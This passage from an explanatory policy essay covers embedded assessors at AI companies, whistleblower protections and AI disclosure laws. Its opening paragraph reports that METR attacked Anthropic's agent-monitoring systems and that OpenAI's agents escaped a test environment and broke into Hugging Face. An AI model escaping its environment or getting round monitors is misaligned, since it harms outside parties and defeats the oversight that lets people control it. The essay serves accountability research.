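An embedded assessor works inside a company with roughly an employee's access, and so can see unpublished results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The assessors could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

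Both companies' chief executives have since promised to host more assessors. Charnock and colleagues want the assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, the company could remove sensitive information but could not change the conclusions, and the assessors would state whether a removal affected those conclusions. These terms are much stronger than the contract in OpenAI's excerpt, which lets the company block a whole publication.

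The promises come from companies that keep their leading models closed, and the two visits covered AI agents that the companies use internally. The method could also help with open-weight models. For example, an assessor at Alibaba could check whether Qwen3.8's training tasks used the server addresses that the model later contacted. But a company that expects an assessor to find something embarrassing has little reason to invite one unless customers or the law demand it.

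### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know about a hidden result, and their contracts can keep them quiet even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the promise.

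California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks when they report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. An employee who knows that a model writes insecure code, or gives dangerous advice to one person at a time, would probably have to rely on other laws for protection. The act also doesn't protect reports to the public or to the firms running copies of the model, though these are the people who could act on them.

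The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Many open-weight developers are in China, where neither law gives employees much practical protection.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from some of its documentation rules. To qualify, the developer must use a free licence and publish the weights, the architecture and usage information. Exempt developers don't have to prepare detailed technical documents for regulators and downstream developers, but they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Llama's licence probably doesn't qualify, because very large companies need Meta's permission to use the model.

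The exemption ends if a model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The model's developer must then evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties come close to the combination of testing and reporting that disclosure theory supports. But the full results go to the European Commission's AI Office, and downstream developers may see only a summary or nothing.

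The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and that its training, including that of the model it was built on, took about 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

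This leaves out the later training by trial and error, but it suggests that one of the largest open-weight models of early 2026 was below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it.

California requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 goes further. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. An auditor could notice if a company's public summary left out a result that the law required it to include.

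These laws apply first to the biggest companies, most of which keep their best models closed. Unless the Commission designates a model like Kimi K2.5, its developer may have a European duty to summarise the training data but no duty under these laws to test the model for dangerous capabilities or publish the results.
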